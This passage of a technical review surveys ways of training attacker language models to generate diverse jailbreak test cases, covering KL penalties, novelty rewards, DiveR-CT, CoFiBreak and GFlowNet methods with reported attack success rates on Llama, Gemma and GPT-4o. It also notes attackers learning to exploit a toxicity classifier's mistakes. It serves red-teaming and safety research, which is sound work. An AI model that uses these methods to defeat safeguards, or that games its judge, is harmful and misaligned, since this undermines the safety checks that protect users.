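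Some of the later decline occurred because the test cases got longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. In two runs, the average length roughly doubled. When Tava compared test cases of similar length, ADR at round 12 was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length accounts for roughly a fifth of the decline. That comparison was not originally planned, and its confidence intervals extend slightly above 0.75 but stay below 1.

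The runs also narrowed in different ways. By the last update, hypothetical or fictional framing accounted for 79% of successful test cases in run 1 but 32% in run 3, which still often used three other tactics. The two runs had almost the same ADR, so runs can lose similar amounts of embedding distance and still have very different mixes of tactics.

The evaluation used only 26 requests, the same ones for all three runs, and one request had too few valid test cases for the diversity comparison. Tava tested one training setup, with no comparison run against a fixed target, so the study cannot show whether co-training sped up or slowed the narrowing. Tava also decided to stop after seeing ADR fall clearly below 0.75 in every run. The final figures therefore somewhat overstate the evidence for a reduction, because ADR had sometimes recovered from earlier drops. In run 1, it rose from 0.66 to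 0.83 within two updates.

Wallace and colleagues first trained their attacker against a single target model and report that using several targets improved diversity. This suggests that the attacker loses some diversity by specializing in one model's weaknesses.

### Narrowing that comes from training

An attacker can lose diversity even when the objective does not require it. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple problem with several equally good options and one bad one. It proves that without a KL penalty, two standard algorithms, including a simplified GRPO, eventually converge to a single good option.

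Small batches help explain why pursuing attack success reduces diversity. Suppose an attacker could write 100 equally successful test cases but writes only 16 per batch. Each batch omits at least 84 of them, and rewarding the ones that appear makes the rest less likely. The rewarded cases are then more likely to appear in the next batch and be rewarded again, so a difference that began by chance tends to grow.

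*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that a more common test case can extend its lead over an equally successful one even without sampling noise. In the paper's simplified model, the push on each test case is its probability times its advantage. The advantage is the test case's reward minus the current average. Suppose two test cases always succeed and have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and the other 50% of attempts fail. The average reward is 0.5, so both successes have an advantage of 0.5. But the pushes are 0.15 and 0.10, so the more common test case pulls further ahead.

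Sinha and colleagues overstate what their equation shows when they conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, even when rewards are equal. As failures disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and both advantages approach zero, so the lead grows more and more slowly. If every test case succeeds from the start, their equation predicts no drift.

They also argue that a KL penalty merely opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. Dang and colleagues' result is more favourable to the penalty, as they proved that one of the algorithms, when used with it, keeps the good options in their initial proportions. But their problem has only a few options and they train until the results settle, whereas a real attacker chooses among an enormous number of texts and stops training much earlier.

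When few test cases earn a reward, the attacks that happen to succeed early have more influence on training. Perez and colleagues used batches of 16 questions and began reinforcement learning with an attacker that succeeded 8.7% of the time. At that rate, an average batch would contain about 1.4 successes, and nearly a quarter of batches would contain none. Their graded reward still gave some guidance in those batches, but Tava's pass-or-fail reward gives none when all 16 test cases for a request fail. At first, only 39% of Tava's groups of 16 contained both successes and failures and could therefore affect training. The share later rose to 89%.

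Poor exploration can then keep the attacker on its current tactics. *Active Attacks* describes how an attacker that finds high-reward prompts is discouraged from exploring new regions. Suppose its usual tactic succeeds 80% of the time, and a new one succeeds 10% of the time at first but could reach 90% with practice. GRPO would usually make the new tactic less probable before the attacker had improved it, because early attempts at the tactic score below the group's average.

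Attackers also lose diversity because a model has a limited ability to represent the best mixture of outputs. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of which succeed. One attacker succeeds 93% of the time and spreads its successes in the same proportions as the reference model. Another succeeds 98% of the time but produces the same output 88% of the time. The second attacker scores better on the objective when λ is below about 0.06. A varied attacker that never failed would score better than both at a small enough λ, but a real model may be unable to separate successes from failures so precisely, and concentrating on a reliable pattern is easier.

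Tava's results fit this explanation. With pass-or-fail rewards and a KL weight of only 0.005, the best possible attacker would keep roughly the untrained attacker's mix of successful tactics. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes used hypothetical framing, but it accounted for 63% of successes in the last three batches of training. However, 20 successes is a small sample, and some of the shift may have occurred because the target had learned to refuse other tactics.

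A stronger KL penalty can limit this narrowing, but how much it reduces success depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalties on tasks unrelated to red teaming. On one task, the untrained model was already very diverse, so a penalty weight of 0.3 preserved that diversity by keeping the model close to its starting point, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 83% of problems. On a mathematical task, the same weight led to success on only 21% of problems by the same measure, compared with 82% for a method that rehearses earlier solutions.

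## Rewarding novelty and setting limits during reinforcement learning

A KL penalty can slow the narrowing of an attacker model's range of test cases, but it doesn't reward the model for trying anything new. Some researchers therefore reward the attacker for test cases that differ from earlier ones. Others stop rewarding extra harm or fluency once the test cases reach a set level.

### The reward in curiosity-driven red teaming

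In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) borrowed an idea from research on exploration, in which a program earns a reward for novelty as well as for its main task. Their attacker's reward for a test case x is

reward = harm − β log(p(x) / p_ref(x)) − λ_E log p(x) − P(gibberish) + λ_W × wording novelty + λ_M × meaning novelty

| Term | Weight | What raises the reward |
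|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 1 | A response that the judge considers more likely to be toxic |
| KL penalty | β = 0.001 | Staying close to the reference model |
| Entropy bonus | λ_E = 0.01 | Spreading probability over many texts |
| Gibberish penalty | 1 | Text that a classifier accepts as meaningful |
| Wording novelty | λ_W = 1 | Sharing few word sequences with earlier test cases |
| Meaning novelty | λ_M = 1 | An embedding unlike those of earlier test cases |

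Wording novelty is the negative of a new test case's Self-BLEU score against everything the attacker has written during training. Meaning novelty is the negative of the test case's average cosine similarity to those same earlier outputs.

The entropy bonus partly cancels the KL penalty. With only the harm score and these two terms, the derivation for the KL penalty now gives a best attacker of

p(x) = p_ref(x)^(β / (β + λ_E)) × exp(harm / (β + λ_E)) / Z

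With the weights in the table, the exponent on p_ref is 1/11 and the harm score is divided by 0.011. If the reference model assigns one prompt a thousandth of the probability of another with the same harm score, the best attacker still generates it about half as often. The reference model therefore does little to protect fluency, which is why the gibberish penalty is useful. Variety also gets little protection, because a test case whose harm score is 0.1 higher is about 8,900 times as likely.

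When Hong and colleagues added only the entropy bonus, embedding diversity rose slightly and wording diversity did not change. An attacker can be random without writing anything new, for example by picking at random among ten old test cases. The novelty terms depend on earlier test cases, so a repeated one earns less. Adding wording novelty improved both kinds of diversity, and all three additions together gave the most diversity at a similar success rate.

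### What the novelty rewards achieved

The attacker was a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. In one task, it added a few words to the opening of a film review to make another GPT-2 model continue the review offensively. The novelty rewards made these test cases more varied without lowering their success rate. In another task, the attacker wrote instructions for a GPT-2 chatbot and for Dolly, a model with 7 billion parameters. Here the novelty rewards generally increased both diversity and success compared with plain reinforcement learning, perhaps because successful instructions were harder to find and exploration helped the attacker discover them.

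Hong and colleagues also tried simpler remedies. No KL weight matched the novelty rewards on both success and diversity. More random sampling increased diversity, but by much less than the novelty rewards did. Another method rewarded variety in the target's responses instead of in the test cases, but the attacker learned to repeat similar questions that drew varied answers.

Their most striking result is less convincing. They found 196 prompts that drew responses a classifier labeled toxic from Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, which had produced none in an earlier test with the same classifier. However, the examples in the main text are harmless questions with harmless but muddled replies. In one reply, which the classifier scored as 94% likely to be toxic, the model explained that a language model cannot become a doctor. In another, it told the user that college football was not a real activity.

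Sixteen people also wrote a total of 100 prompts for this model, and none drew a response that scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence for the strength of automated red teaming. The result may instead show that the attacker had found the classifier's mistakes, which people trying to provoke real abuse would have no reason to look for. A novelty reward makes this problem worse, since it encourages an attacker to find many different mistakes.

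The novelty weights also need tuning. If they are too high, the attacker's test cases become more novel but succeed less often. The right values can depend on the target model and the task.

### Why average novelty fades

An average over the whole history changes less and less as the history grows. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an attacker writes a near copy of its last test case after t earlier ones, meaning novelty falls by at most about 2/(t + 1). With 100,000 earlier test cases, that limit is about 0.00002.

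Suppose an attacker finds an unusual test case that has a similarity of 0.2 to everything in its history, then writes 16 copies. The table compares the meaning novelty of the original with that of a seventeenth copy.

| Earlier test cases | Before any copies | After 16 copies, average over all | After 16 copies, nearest 16 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.20 | −0.32 | −1.00 |
| 1,000 | −0.20 | −0.21 | −1.00 |
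| 100,000 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −1.00 |

With 100 earlier test cases, about 14 copies are enough to lower the average novelty by 0.1. With 100,000, it takes more than 14,000.

The reason is geometric. If every embedding has length 1, the average similarity of a new embedding e to the history is e · m, where m is the average of all earlier embeddings. The attacker gets the most reward for texts whose embeddings point away from m, and m barely changes once the history is long. Zhao and colleagues plotted the embeddings from curiosity-driven runs and found that, as expected, they extended mainly in one direction.

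Wording novelty fades much less. BLEU compares each word sequence with the earlier text that matches it best, so one earlier copy is enough to lower the reward. However, the attacker can still repeat an idea in new words.

### DiveR-CT's limits and nearest neighbours

DiveR-CT measures how novel a test case's meaning is by comparing it with only the 16 most similar earlier test cases. Once the history contains 16 near copies of a test case, the novelty reward for another is close to its minimum, however many other test cases the history contains.

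The other change is to the harm and gibberish terms. Zhao and colleagues keep the KL penalty, entropy bonus and novelty terms as rewards, but turn harm and fluency into limits:

maximize the average of (novelty + entropy bonus − KL penalty)

subject to: average harm score ≥ threshold, and average probability of gibberish ≤ 0.1

Each limit has a weight that adjusts itself during training. Leaving out a small momentum term, the rule for harm is

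new weight = old weight × exp(0.2 × old weight × (threshold − average harm score))

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the weight is 1. The weight rises by about 4% if the latest batch has an average harm score of 0.5, and falls by about 4% if the average is 0.9. Larger weights change faster, but the weight cannot exceed 10. In one run that Zhao and colleagues plotted, the weight quickly reached this cap and stayed high for about the first 200 steps, while the attacker was still learning to succeed.

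The limits apply to averages, so individual test cases can fall short. An attacker can reach an average harm score of 0.7 with seven test cases that score 1 and three that score 0. At any given point in training, a test case that scores 0.96 still receives a higher reward than one that scores 0.83, although Zhao and colleagues argue for treating the two equally. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, this extra reward shrinks once the average passes the threshold.

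The weight and the harm scores tend to rise and fall in waves. When the average passes the threshold, the weight drops and the attacker concentrates on novelty until too many test cases fail, and then the weight rises again. The researchers need the attacker only for its test cases, so these waves are not a problem, as they would be in a model meant for users. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each dip helps the attacker leave familiar topics, though they did not test this by removing the waves.

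### Diversity at matched success

A method can look more diverse just because it succeeds less often. Zhao and colleagues therefore tuned the harm weight in curiosity-driven red teaming until its attack success rate roughly matched DiveR-CT's at each of three thresholds. The attacker and target started from the same small GPT-2 chatbot. The researchers ran each method three times, generating 512,000 test cases per run.

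In the table, lexical diversity is 1 minus Self-BLEU, and the embedding-based Vendi scores are again the published figures multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Setting | ASR | Lexical diversity | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | Harm weight 1 | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 10 |
| Curiosity-driven | Harm weight 1 | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 76 |
| DiveR-CT | Threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 110 |
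| Curiosity-driven | Harm weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 84 |
| DiveR-CT | Threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 123 |
| Curiosity-driven | Harm weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 83 |
| DiveR-CT | Threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 128 |

Novelty rewards made by far the largest difference. DiveR-CT then improved lexical diversity from 0.57 to 0.75 at about 87% attack success, a gap more than twice its standard error. The gap in mean cosine distance was smaller than its standard error, but that measure detects repetition poorly.

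For DiveR-CT, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced attack success by 18 percentage points and raised lexical diversity by 0.09. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced success by another 20 points and raised diversity by only 0.01, so there was little reason to go below 0.7 on this target.

Thresholds also made success easier to control. DiveR-CT's success rate stayed within about four points of its threshold. In curiosity-driven red teaming, cutting the harm weight from 1 to 0.4 lowered success by 18 points, and cutting it by another 0.1 lowered success by 25. When Zhao and colleagues targeted Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models instead, the curiosity method's success rate fell sharply at its default weight. DiveR-CT kept a higher success rate, and its test cases were still more diverse.

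Neither DiveR-CT nor the curiosity method produced test cases that read much like human writing. Zhao and colleagues used BLEU to measure the test cases' overlap with harmful questions in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset. At an attack success rate of about 69%, DiveR-CT scored 0.070 and the curiosity method 0.040. The untrained attacker scored 0.170 but succeeded only 0.1% of the time. Many of DiveR-CT's published test cases are roughly grammatical but include many unrelated details, which increase the distance between the test cases' embeddings without revealing a new kind of failure.

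### Which of DiveR-CT's changes helped

Zhao and colleagues also changed one part of DiveR-CT at a time, keeping the threshold at 0.7. All the versions below had success rates between 68% and 70%.

| Version | Lexical diversity | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiveR-CT | 0.834 | 0.391 | 123 |
| Fluency as a reward to maximize | 0.811 | 0.385 | 120 |
| Novelty against the whole history | 0.792 | 0.411 | 117 |
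| Novelty against the single nearest test case | 0.837 | 0.388 | 113 |
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 0.802 | 0.363 | 84 |

Treating fluency as a constraint gave slightly better results than treating it as a reward, but the differences were within the variation between runs. Hong and colleagues had found the gibberish penalty easy to satisfy, so it probably had little effect on the attacker in either form.

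Measuring novelty against the whole history gave the highest mean cosine distance, which is close to what that version maximizes, but lower scores on the other two measures. Its Vendi score was still far above the curiosity method's, so most of DiveR-CT's advantage in variety of meaning at this success rate seems to come from the limits rather than the nearest neighbours. For variety in wording, the limits alone raised a version of the Vendi score based on shared word sequences, from 559 to 896, but did not improve 1 minus Self-BLEU.

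Nearest neighbours did help when Zhao and colleagues added them to curiosity-driven red teaming, giving a Vendi score of 102 at 48% success, compared with 83 at 44% for the original method. But the same harm weight had given 69% success without the nearest neighbours, which again shows that success is hard to control with a fixed weight.

These comparisons come from DiveR-CT's own developers. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, allows fairer tests. It implements five methods in a common code base, including plain reinforcement learning, curiosity-driven red teaming and DiveR-CT, so that they differ only in their novelty rewards and constraints.

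### Rewarding novelty only when an attack works

In both curiosity-driven red teaming and DiveR-CT, a test case earns its novelty reward even if it fails. CoFiBreak, by Song and colleagues, has a success gate, a minimum score that a test case must reach before novelty counts. The attacker plans 28 conversations for each harmful request, and a judge scores the target's final response on alignment with the request, compliance and detail, each from 0 to 1:

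score = ½ × alignment × (compliance + detail)

Conversations that score above 0.45 and follow the required format pass the gate. The others can earn only the reward for success and format. The full calculation is

total = success + 0.7 × rare tactics + 0.21 × difference from the group + 0.21 × difference from recent test cases

Song and colleagues standardize each term by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For the novelty terms, they calculate both using only the conversations that passed the gate. Training uses GRPO, so a conversation with a positive total becomes more likely.

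The table shows an invented group of four test cases with a single novelty term that has a weight of 0.7.

| Test case | Score | Novelty | Total with gate | Total without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual success | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Usual success | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Unusual failure | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Usual failure | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −1.6 |

Without the gate, training would make the unusual failure slightly more probable. With it, both failures become less probable.

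For the rare-tactics term, a judge labels each turn of a conversation with any of seven broad tactics. If p_k is tactic k's share of the labels in one conversation and q_k is its average share among conversations that passed the gate, the raw score is

rarity = −Σ p_k log q_k + 0.3 × Σ p_k log p_k

Suppose tactic A has an average share of 80% and tactic B has 20%. A conversation that uses only A scores 0.22, one that uses only B scores 1.61, and an even mix scores 0.71. The second sum slightly favours conversations that use fewer tactics. Song and colleagues could not just reward the group's overall variety, because every conversation would receive the same amount, which would cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

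An attacker could vary its tactics and still reuse the same phrasing or output format, so the other two terms compare embeddings after removing the intent. One measures the distance to the most similar successful conversation in the group, and the other the average distance to the 16 nearest conversations from recent training steps.

The novelty terms reduced attack success only slightly on Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in training. SEMA starts from the same model as CoFiBreak and uses the same success reward, but without the novelty terms. On HarmBench requests, both reached an ASR@10 of 98.1%, and CoFiBreak's ASR@1 was 68.6% against SEMA's 70.6%. CoFiBreak's diversity after intent removal was 0.36, compared with 0.20 for SEMA. Results on other targets were mixed. Against GPT-5-mini, CoFiBreak had a higher ASR@1 than SEMA on HarmBench (10.7% against 5.7%) but a lower one on AdvBench (3.8%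 against 6.5%).

### What happens without the gate

Song and colleagues tested variations of the reward on 30 HarmBench requests, with five attempts at each. Diversity here is the mean embedding distance between attempts at the same request, on their halved scale and without intent removal.

| Version | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reward, gate at 0.45 | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
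| No gate | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |
| Gate at 0.3 | 62.7% | 93.3% | 0.270 |
| Gate at 0.6 | 56.7% | 86.7% | 0.268 |
| No rare-tactics term | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.235 |
| No embedding terms | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.177 |
| No intent removal | 70.7% | 100.0% | 0.220 |

Removing the gate gave the highest diversity, but this score includes failed attempts. Of the 150 attempts, about 62 succeeded without the gate and 100 with it. The extra diversity may therefore come largely from failed attempts, which are of little use for safety training.

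With so few attempts, differences in ASR@1 of less than about 11 percentage points could be due to chance. The drop without the gate is well above that, but the table doesn't show that a gate of 0.45 is better than 0.3 or 0.6, or that the rare-tactics term improves success.

Song and colleagues also scaled all the novelty weights together. ASR@5 was 100% at about a third of the usual weights, 93.3% at the usual weights and 73.3% at about twice those weights. Novelty weights can therefore be too high even with a gate, because among successful test cases, a large weight can still favour unusual approaches that work less reliably.

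A success gate also has no effect while almost every test case fails. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) describes a different gate for the start of training. A test case can earn a diversity reward if it matches the assigned request, whether or not the target complies. The reasoning is that strict requirements this early can keep the attacker repeating the first approach that works.

### When a diversity term made training collapse

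In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B to write test cases for any goal described in plain language, and tested a diversity term in this attacker. The training goals were mostly to elicit toxic or sexual content. The researchers then tested the attacker on goals outside its training, such as making a target write code that imports nonexistent software packages.

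Without a diversity term, training raised average success from 34% to 85% on the training goals and from 21% to 29% on the new ones. The successful test cases were slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for low average similarity to a fixed set of test cases from the untrained model, and gave it the same weight as the reward for success.

With Qwen3-8B as both target and judge, the diversity term slightly lowered success on the training goals and raised it on the new ones. The successful test cases also became more diverse than the untrained model's. The setup that had worked best without the term used Gemma 3 12B as both target and judge, and trained for three passes through the data instead of one. With the term, training in this setup collapsed and success on the training goals became extremely low.

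Each result comes from a single run, and the two setups differ in several ways, so the cause of the collapse is unclear. Padmakumar and colleagues call it inexplicable and suggest that more tuning might prevent it. One possible cause is that the attacker received the novelty reward even when its test cases failed, so it could reliably earn reward just by moving away from the fixed set. The paper gives the reward for a successful attack as 1.0 in one place and 0.2 in another. If 0.2 is right for these runs, a modest increase in novelty earned as much reward as a successful attack.

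Another weakness of a fixed comparison set is that it doesn't penalize repetition. The set doesn't grow, so the reward doesn't fade as it does in curiosity-driven red teaming, but an attacker that finds one test case far from the set can keep repeating it for the same reward. When Padmakumar and colleagues read samples from the attacker trained with the diversity term, they could not identify any new features, even though measured diversity had risen.

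### What each control sets and how to tell when it is wrong

| Control | What it sets | Signs that it is too weak | Signs that it is too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm weight or success threshold | How often test cases succeed | Varied test cases that mostly fail | Near copies, or successes that a second judge rejects |
| KL penalty | How far the attacker can move from the reference model | Rapid narrowing or unnatural text | Success stays close to the untrained attacker's |
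| Entropy bonus | How random the attacker's output is | Repeated sampling gives the same few texts | Success falls as the output becomes erratic |
| Fluency penalty or limit | How much gibberish the attacker writes | Gibberish with moderate harm scores | Bland test cases, or none in less common languages |
| Novelty weight | How much being different counts compared with succeeding | The attacker keeps repeating itself | Success collapses, or unrelated details fill the test cases |
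| History used for novelty | Which earlier test cases count as repeats | With a short history, old test cases return | With an average over a long history, copies keep their reward |
| Success gate | Which test cases can earn a novelty reward | Unusual failures become more common | Too few test cases pass for novelty to have any effect |

Several of these problems lower the success rate, so the developer needs to read the failed test cases to find the cause. If they resemble the untrained attacker's, the KL penalty is probably too strong. If they are strange or off topic, the novelty weight is a more likely cause.

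The developer also needs to check diversity throughout training, since an attacker's range of attacks can narrow while its success rate is still rising. Tava therefore recommends tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success. If a self-adjusting weight stays at its cap, the attacker cannot reach the threshold against that target, and the developer should lower the threshold or start from a stronger attacker.

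## Sampling test cases in proportion to their reward

Novelty rewards and limits work against an objective that favours the highest-scoring test case, whereas Lee and colleagues replaced the objective. They trained the attacker model to write each test case with probability proportional to its reward, so a test case with half the reward of the best one appears half as often. Their method comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a family of models that researchers also use to propose varied designs for molecules and biological sequences.

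### The reward and its two temperatures

The reward multiplies a harm term by a fluency term:

R(x) = harm(x)^(1/β) × p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

Here harm(x) is the judge's score for the target model's responses to test case x, and p_ref(x) is the reference model's probability for the whole text. The constants β and γ are temperatures. Lowering β gives differences in harm more weight, and lowering γ does the same for fluency. Lee and colleagues used β = 0.1 and γ = 1 in their main experiments.

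The table shows how β affects an attacker that can write only four prompts, which are equally fluent and have harm scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1.

| β | Share of the 0.9 prompt | Share of each 0.8 prompt | Share of the 0.1 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 31% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 19% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A β of 1 gives the most even mixture, but weak test cases can then dominate because there are so many of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 fluent prompts and 100 million strings of gibberish, sampling by raw score produced almost only gibberish. With β = 0.1, the fluent prompts would make up about 79% of the output, even without the fluency term.

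To estimate the harm score, Lee and colleagues sample five responses and average the logarithms of the judge's scores, which favours test cases that reliably elicit harmful responses. If four responses score 0.9 and one scores 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.72, but averaging the logarithms and then exponentiating gives 0.37.

### The trajectory balance loss

To turn rewards into probabilities, one has to divide each reward by Z, the total reward of all possible texts. Nobody can add up that total, so the training program learns an estimate of Z along with the attacker. For each test case, it calculates the trajectory balance loss (the trajectory is the sequence of tokens) and adjusts the attacker and the estimate to reduce it:

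loss = (log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

The loss is zero when p(x) = R(x)/Z. If Z is 4 and a test case has a reward of 0.4, the attacker should generate it 10% of the time. At 5%, the loss is (log 0.5)², or 0.48, and training makes the test case more probable. At 20%, the loss is also 0.48, but training makes the test case less probable, even though it succeeds. Reinforcement learning without a penalty does not limit how common a successful test case can become.

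This loss was hard to tune. Lee and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 1, and found that some made the attacker's prompts much less diverse while others made them much less successful. The attacker did well against GPT-2 and Dolly, two models with little safety training, but its success rate dropped against safety-trained models. The researchers suspect that too few prompts earned a high reward against those models.

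### Retraining on every prompt that passes

The researchers address this with a second training stage. During the first stage, they save every prompt with a harm score above 0.7 and a total log-probability above −100. They then go back to the attacker as it was before GFlowNet training and fine-tune it to imitate the saved prompts, weighting them equally. A longer prompt whose low likelihood gave it a tiny reward in the first stage therefore counts as much as a shorter one, as long as both pass the two thresholds.

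The second stage is fast because it needs no new responses from the target. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the first stage took about 42 hours and the second about two hours, while plain reinforcement learning took 127 hours.

The table gives success rates for attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, then tested on other models without further training. Each attacker generated 1,024 prompts, and the rates are averages over five runs.

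| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting, no training | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% | 24.9% | 25.5% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 14.7% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 67.8% | 66.6% |

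Plain reinforcement learning had collapsed to essentially a single prompt, so its result on a new model was close to all or nothing. It scored 0% on nine of the ten other models in the full comparison and beat every other method on the tenth, Mistral. The two-stage attacker succeeded 23% to 77% of the time on those ten models. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

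The second stage accounts for most of this success. After the first stage alone, the attacker did worse than few-shot prompting on Gemma-2b-it and on nine of the ten other models. GFlowNet training was still useful for collecting prompts. Against Llama 2, it found 9,021 prompts that passed both thresholds, while curiosity-driven red teaming found none. Tuning the curiosity method's harm weight better might have helped it.

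Lee and colleagues also reused the saved prompts to attack new targets. For each target, they rescored the prompts, filtered them again and repeated only the second stage. The resulting attacker succeeded much more often than the original one did on the same models.

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to newer models in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, training a small Qwen3 attacker against Gemma 3 4B. The attack success rate rose from 8% after supervised fine-tuning to 79% after both GFlowNet stages, and the average similarity between test cases fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The English attacks worked almost as well on the larger Gemma 3 12B, but the Turkish attacks succeeded much less often. The researchers attribute this drop to the Turkish test cases being more similar to one another, although the two models may also handle Turkish differently.

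Sampling in proportion to reward does not protect against a bad judge. When Lee and colleagues trained the attacker with a hate-speech classifier as the judge, the attacker wrote prompts that Llama 2 plainly refused. The classifier scored some of those refusals at 0.90 or above, while Llama Guard scored the same ones at 0.02 or below.

### The same ideal as penalized reinforcement learning

Under a KL penalty, the optimal attacker generates test case x with probability p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/λ) / Z. With γ = 1, the GFlowNet's target distribution is p_ref(x) × harm(x)^(1/β) / Z. Since harm^(1/β) equals exp(log harm / β), the two distributions are identical if the reinforcement learning reward r is the logarithm of the harm score and λ = β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) showed that maximizing a KL-penalized reward amounts to minimizing the divergence from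 this distribution. Lee and colleagues note that for sequences, GFlowNets are equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness.

Perfect training by either method would therefore produce the same attacker. That attacker would give every output some probability, from which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. But the probability can be negligible: in the four-prompt example with λ = 0.01, each of the two prompts scoring 0.8 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a sample of 1,000 test cases would probably contain neither.

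Kwon and colleagues show that their version of the GFlowNet loss gives the same average update as KL-penalized reinforcement learning when the test cases come from the current attacker. This supports an objection in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) to FlowRL, a GFlowNet-style method for training models to reason. The objection is that FlowRL measures its error over the model's own outputs, so the model can still settle on a few kinds of answer. By this measure, an attacker that omits a tenth of the ideal distribution and reproduces the rest in proportion has a divergence of only −log 0.9, or 0.11.

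Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the output's current probability, so that the attacker samples test cases in proportion to their reward without a GFlowNet loss. If two test cases always succeed and the attacker writes them 30% and 20% of the time, their adjusted rewards are 3.3 and 5, so training favors the rarer one. A KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only controls how close the attacker stays to the reference model.

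Since GFlowNets and reinforcement learning can have the same ideal distribution, GFlowNets' better results must come from the settings or from how training searches for test cases. Lee and colleagues' comparison does not separate these causes. Their reinforcement learning baseline used the harm score as the reward, not its logarithm, so its target distribution was different.

### Learning from stored test cases

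The main practical difference from standard reinforcement learning is that a GFlowNet can train on text from any model. Its trajectory balance loss depends only on the text's reward and its current probability under the attacker. Standard reinforcement learning estimates the average reward from what the attacker is writing now, so it can make little use of old test cases. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, that success may influence only one update, whereas a GFlowNet can store it and train on it many times.

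Lee and colleagues draw about half of their training examples from such a store. The attacker generates the rest, about half of them with a randomly chosen setting that makes its output more or less predictable than usual. This produces test cases that the attacker would rarely generate otherwise.

The store can also add diversity. Kwon and colleagues admit a test case to it only if its cosine similarity to the others is below 0.4. Some of the variety credited to the GFlowNet objective may therefore come from this rule, which resembles a novelty reward.

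*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) extends the use of stored samples. Several processors generate test cases continuously while another trains the attacker on the growing store. With GPT-2 as attacker and target, four processors finished in 1.7 hours, while Lee and colleagues' code took 11.9 hours on one. Success fell only slightly, from 96.6% to 94.5%, but the mean cosine distance fell from 0.65 to 0.42. Using 64 processors raised the distance only to 0.49. With newer Llama models, the distance rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35, and success fell from 100% to 98.1%.

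Stored samples clearly speed up training, but these results don't show that using more of them makes an attacker more diverse. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that training only on the highest-scoring stored samples can cause mode collapse, so they mix in recent samples.

### Comparing test cases in pairs

A poor estimate of Z can disrupt training with the original loss. If the estimate is too high, every test case looks too probable, and training can lower the probability even of those the attacker already writes too rarely. When Kwon and colleagues tried trajectory balance on a molecule-design task, training converged with a starting estimate of 10 but not with 0.

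Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, removes Z by comparing test cases in pairs. Let f(x) = log p(x) − log R(x), so that the trajectory balance loss is (log Z + f(x))². Subtracting one test case's term from another's cancels log Z:

(log Z + f(x₁)) − (log Z + f(x₂)) = f(x₁) − f(x₂)

The pairwise loss is the square of this difference:

loss = (log(p(x₁)/p(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂)))²

If the loss is zero for every pair, f(x) has the same value C for every test case, so p(x) = e^C × R(x). The probabilities must add up to 1, so e^C = 1/Z. The ideal attacker is therefore the same as before, but nobody has to estimate Z.

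Kwon and colleagues compared several ways of avoiding the estimate, all with their Min-K fluency cutoff.

| Treatment of Z | Distinct successful attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Learned estimate | 67 | 85.8% |
| Mean of the batch | 106 | 91.4% |
| Median of the batch | 110 | 86.7% |
| Pairwise comparison | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pairwise comparison, ignoring small reward differences | 121 | 92.2% |

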